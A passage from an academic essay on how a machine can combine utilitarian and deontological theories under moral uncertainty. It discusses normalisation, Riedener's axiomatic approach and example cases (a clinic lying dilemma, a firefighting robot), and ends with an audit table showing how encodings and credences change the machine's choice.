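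Theories can also be combined without a common scale. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) represents utilitarianism with numbers and deontology with true-or-false duties. The people who must approve the system rank the theories, with ties allowed. For each possible outcome of an action, the planner checks whether someone looking back would have grounds for regret because another action could have avoided violating a theory and was less likely to violate it. The planner prefers actions with a low probability of such regret. This method keeps each theory in its own form, but a ranking can't express how confident people are, so someone who slightly prefers deontology would rank the theories the same way as someone who is nearly certain of it.

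### When the encoding matters less

Hedden's examples are extreme, and in many ordinary cases the encoding makes little difference. Before normalisation, changing the penalty for a lie from 1 to 100 moved the clinic's threshold from 0.2 to 0.96. After normalisation, the threshold is between 0.50 and 0.53 under the three encodings that count only the machine's own conduct. If the designer's credence in utilitarianism is above 0.54, the machine lies under all four encodings in the table, so the choice between them doesn't affect what it does.

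Theories also often agree. In the dilemmas that An and Du labelled, the three theories' labels agreed about 75% of the time, even though human judges had disagreed about those cases. MacAskill and colleagues think there is an important objection to choosing an option that every theory forbids when every theory permits another. In the clinic example, if undetected deception counts as a loss of welfare, LIE has the lowest total, 14, and the prohibition, the graded duties and the ranks all put it last too, so the machine will not lie whatever credence it gives each theory. But whether theories agree can depend on the encoding. The utilitarian theory matches the deontological one in rejecting LIE only if the designer rejects hedonism.

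There may also be a way to find a common scale. Riedener (2020), in *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty*, proves a theorem about theories of what is good, much like Harsanyi's about people. Suppose each theory's ranking of options and our own ranking under uncertainty about the theories satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Suppose also that we rank one option above another whenever every theory ranks it at least as high and some theory with positive credence ranks it higher. Then each theory can be given scores such that our ranking orders options by their expected scores, and these scores are unique apart from a shared unit and zero point.

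In the clinic, a designer could ask an ethics panel at what credence in utilitarianism SPLIT and LIE would be equally appropriate. If the answer is 0.8, then 4 × 0.8 must equal k × 0.2, so k is 16 and one lie counts as much as a loss of 16 units of welfare. To test this figure, the designer can ask about a case where lying produces 16 more units of welfare than the alternative. The panel should then be indifferent at a credence of 0.5. If it isn't, either its judgments are inconsistent or the encoding leaves something out.

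Hedden objects that the method assumes what it was supposed to deliver, because the designer must already know what to do under uncertainty in some cases. Hedden reports few intuitions about such cases and suspects most people are the same. The objection is fair against a philosopher who hoped to derive the answer from credences alone, but it has less force against a designer, who has to choose k somehow and would do better to infer it from judgments people can inspect. The theorem still does not apply to absolutists or to anyone who thinks some values are incomparable, since their rankings violate the axioms.

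### Auditing the encodings and the credences separately

It is easy to misidentify why a machine that combines ethical theories made a surprising choice. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) describes a firefighting robot in a burning hospital during a military blockade. One room holds scarce insulin that might save many people later, and another holds an unconscious patient. The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. Because the robot has little time to predict how long the blockade will last, the paper reduces the utilitarian credence to 0.2 for the insulin room only. Utilitarianism scores the insulin room 1 and the patient's room 0, while deontology scores them 0 and 3. The expected scores are 0.2 for the insulin room and 1.2 for the patient's room, so the robot saves the patient.

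With the original credences, the scores would have been 0.6 for the insulin and 1.2 for the patient, so the robot would still have saved the patient. This is because the deontological score for the patient's room is 3. If it were 1, adjusting the credences would change the robot's choice from the insulin to the patient.

Szabo and Modgil also show that letting credences vary by option can make a robot reject an option that every theory ranks highest. In their example, one theory scores the insulin room 1 and the patient's room 0, and another scores them 4 and 3, but the robot chooses the patient's room. They argue that this is acceptable because the theories' reliability differs between the rooms. But the result depends on the zero point the designer picked for the second theory. Subtracting 3 from both of that theory's scores leaves its ranking unchanged but makes the robot choose the insulin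 room.

An audit can separate these influences by changing one at a time. The table does this for the clinic case, using variance normalisation, in the version where LIE also prevents a colleague's two lies. It covers two accounts of welfare, four encodings of deontology and four credences in utilitarianism.

| Welfare | Deontology | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt only | Prohibition | SPLIT | SPLIT | LIE | LIE |
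| Felt only | Graded duties | KEEP | KEEP | LIE | LIE |
| Felt only | Ranks | KEEP | KEEP | LIE | LIE |
| Felt only | Everyone's lies | LIE | LIE | LIE | LIE |
| Deception counts | Prohibition | SPLIT | SPLIT | SPLIT | SPLIT |
| Deception counts | Graded duties | KEEP | SPLIT | SPLIT | SPLIT |
| Deception counts | Ranks | KEEP | KEEP | SPLIT | SPLIT |
| Deception counts | Everyone's lies | LIE | LIE | SPLIT | SPLIT |

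Pairs of settings that differ only in the credence lead to different choices 48% of the time. The figure is 42% for pairs that differ only in the encoding of deontology, and 56% for pairs that differ only in the account of welfare. By this simple measure, the claim that encodings matter most holds in this case only for the utilitarian side, and by a small margin.

The figures depend on what the designer includes. Few deontologists would accept an encoding that counts everyone's lies, so an auditor could reasonably exclude it, which would lower the share for deontological encodings to 33%. The range of credences matters even more. If all the decision-makers give utilitarianism a credence between 0.6 and 0.8, changing the credence within that range or the encoding of deontology never affects the choice, but changing the account of welfare always does. The people responsible for the machine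 should then decide whether a lie that Ana never discovers can harm her, rather than keep debating how much to trust each theory.

An auditor should also vary the list of options and the cases used for normalising, since the option of pouring the drug away moved a threshold further than any switch between the three agent-relative encodings. The audit should list every encoding tried, because a designer who tests only encodings that agree can make it look as if the credences decide the result.
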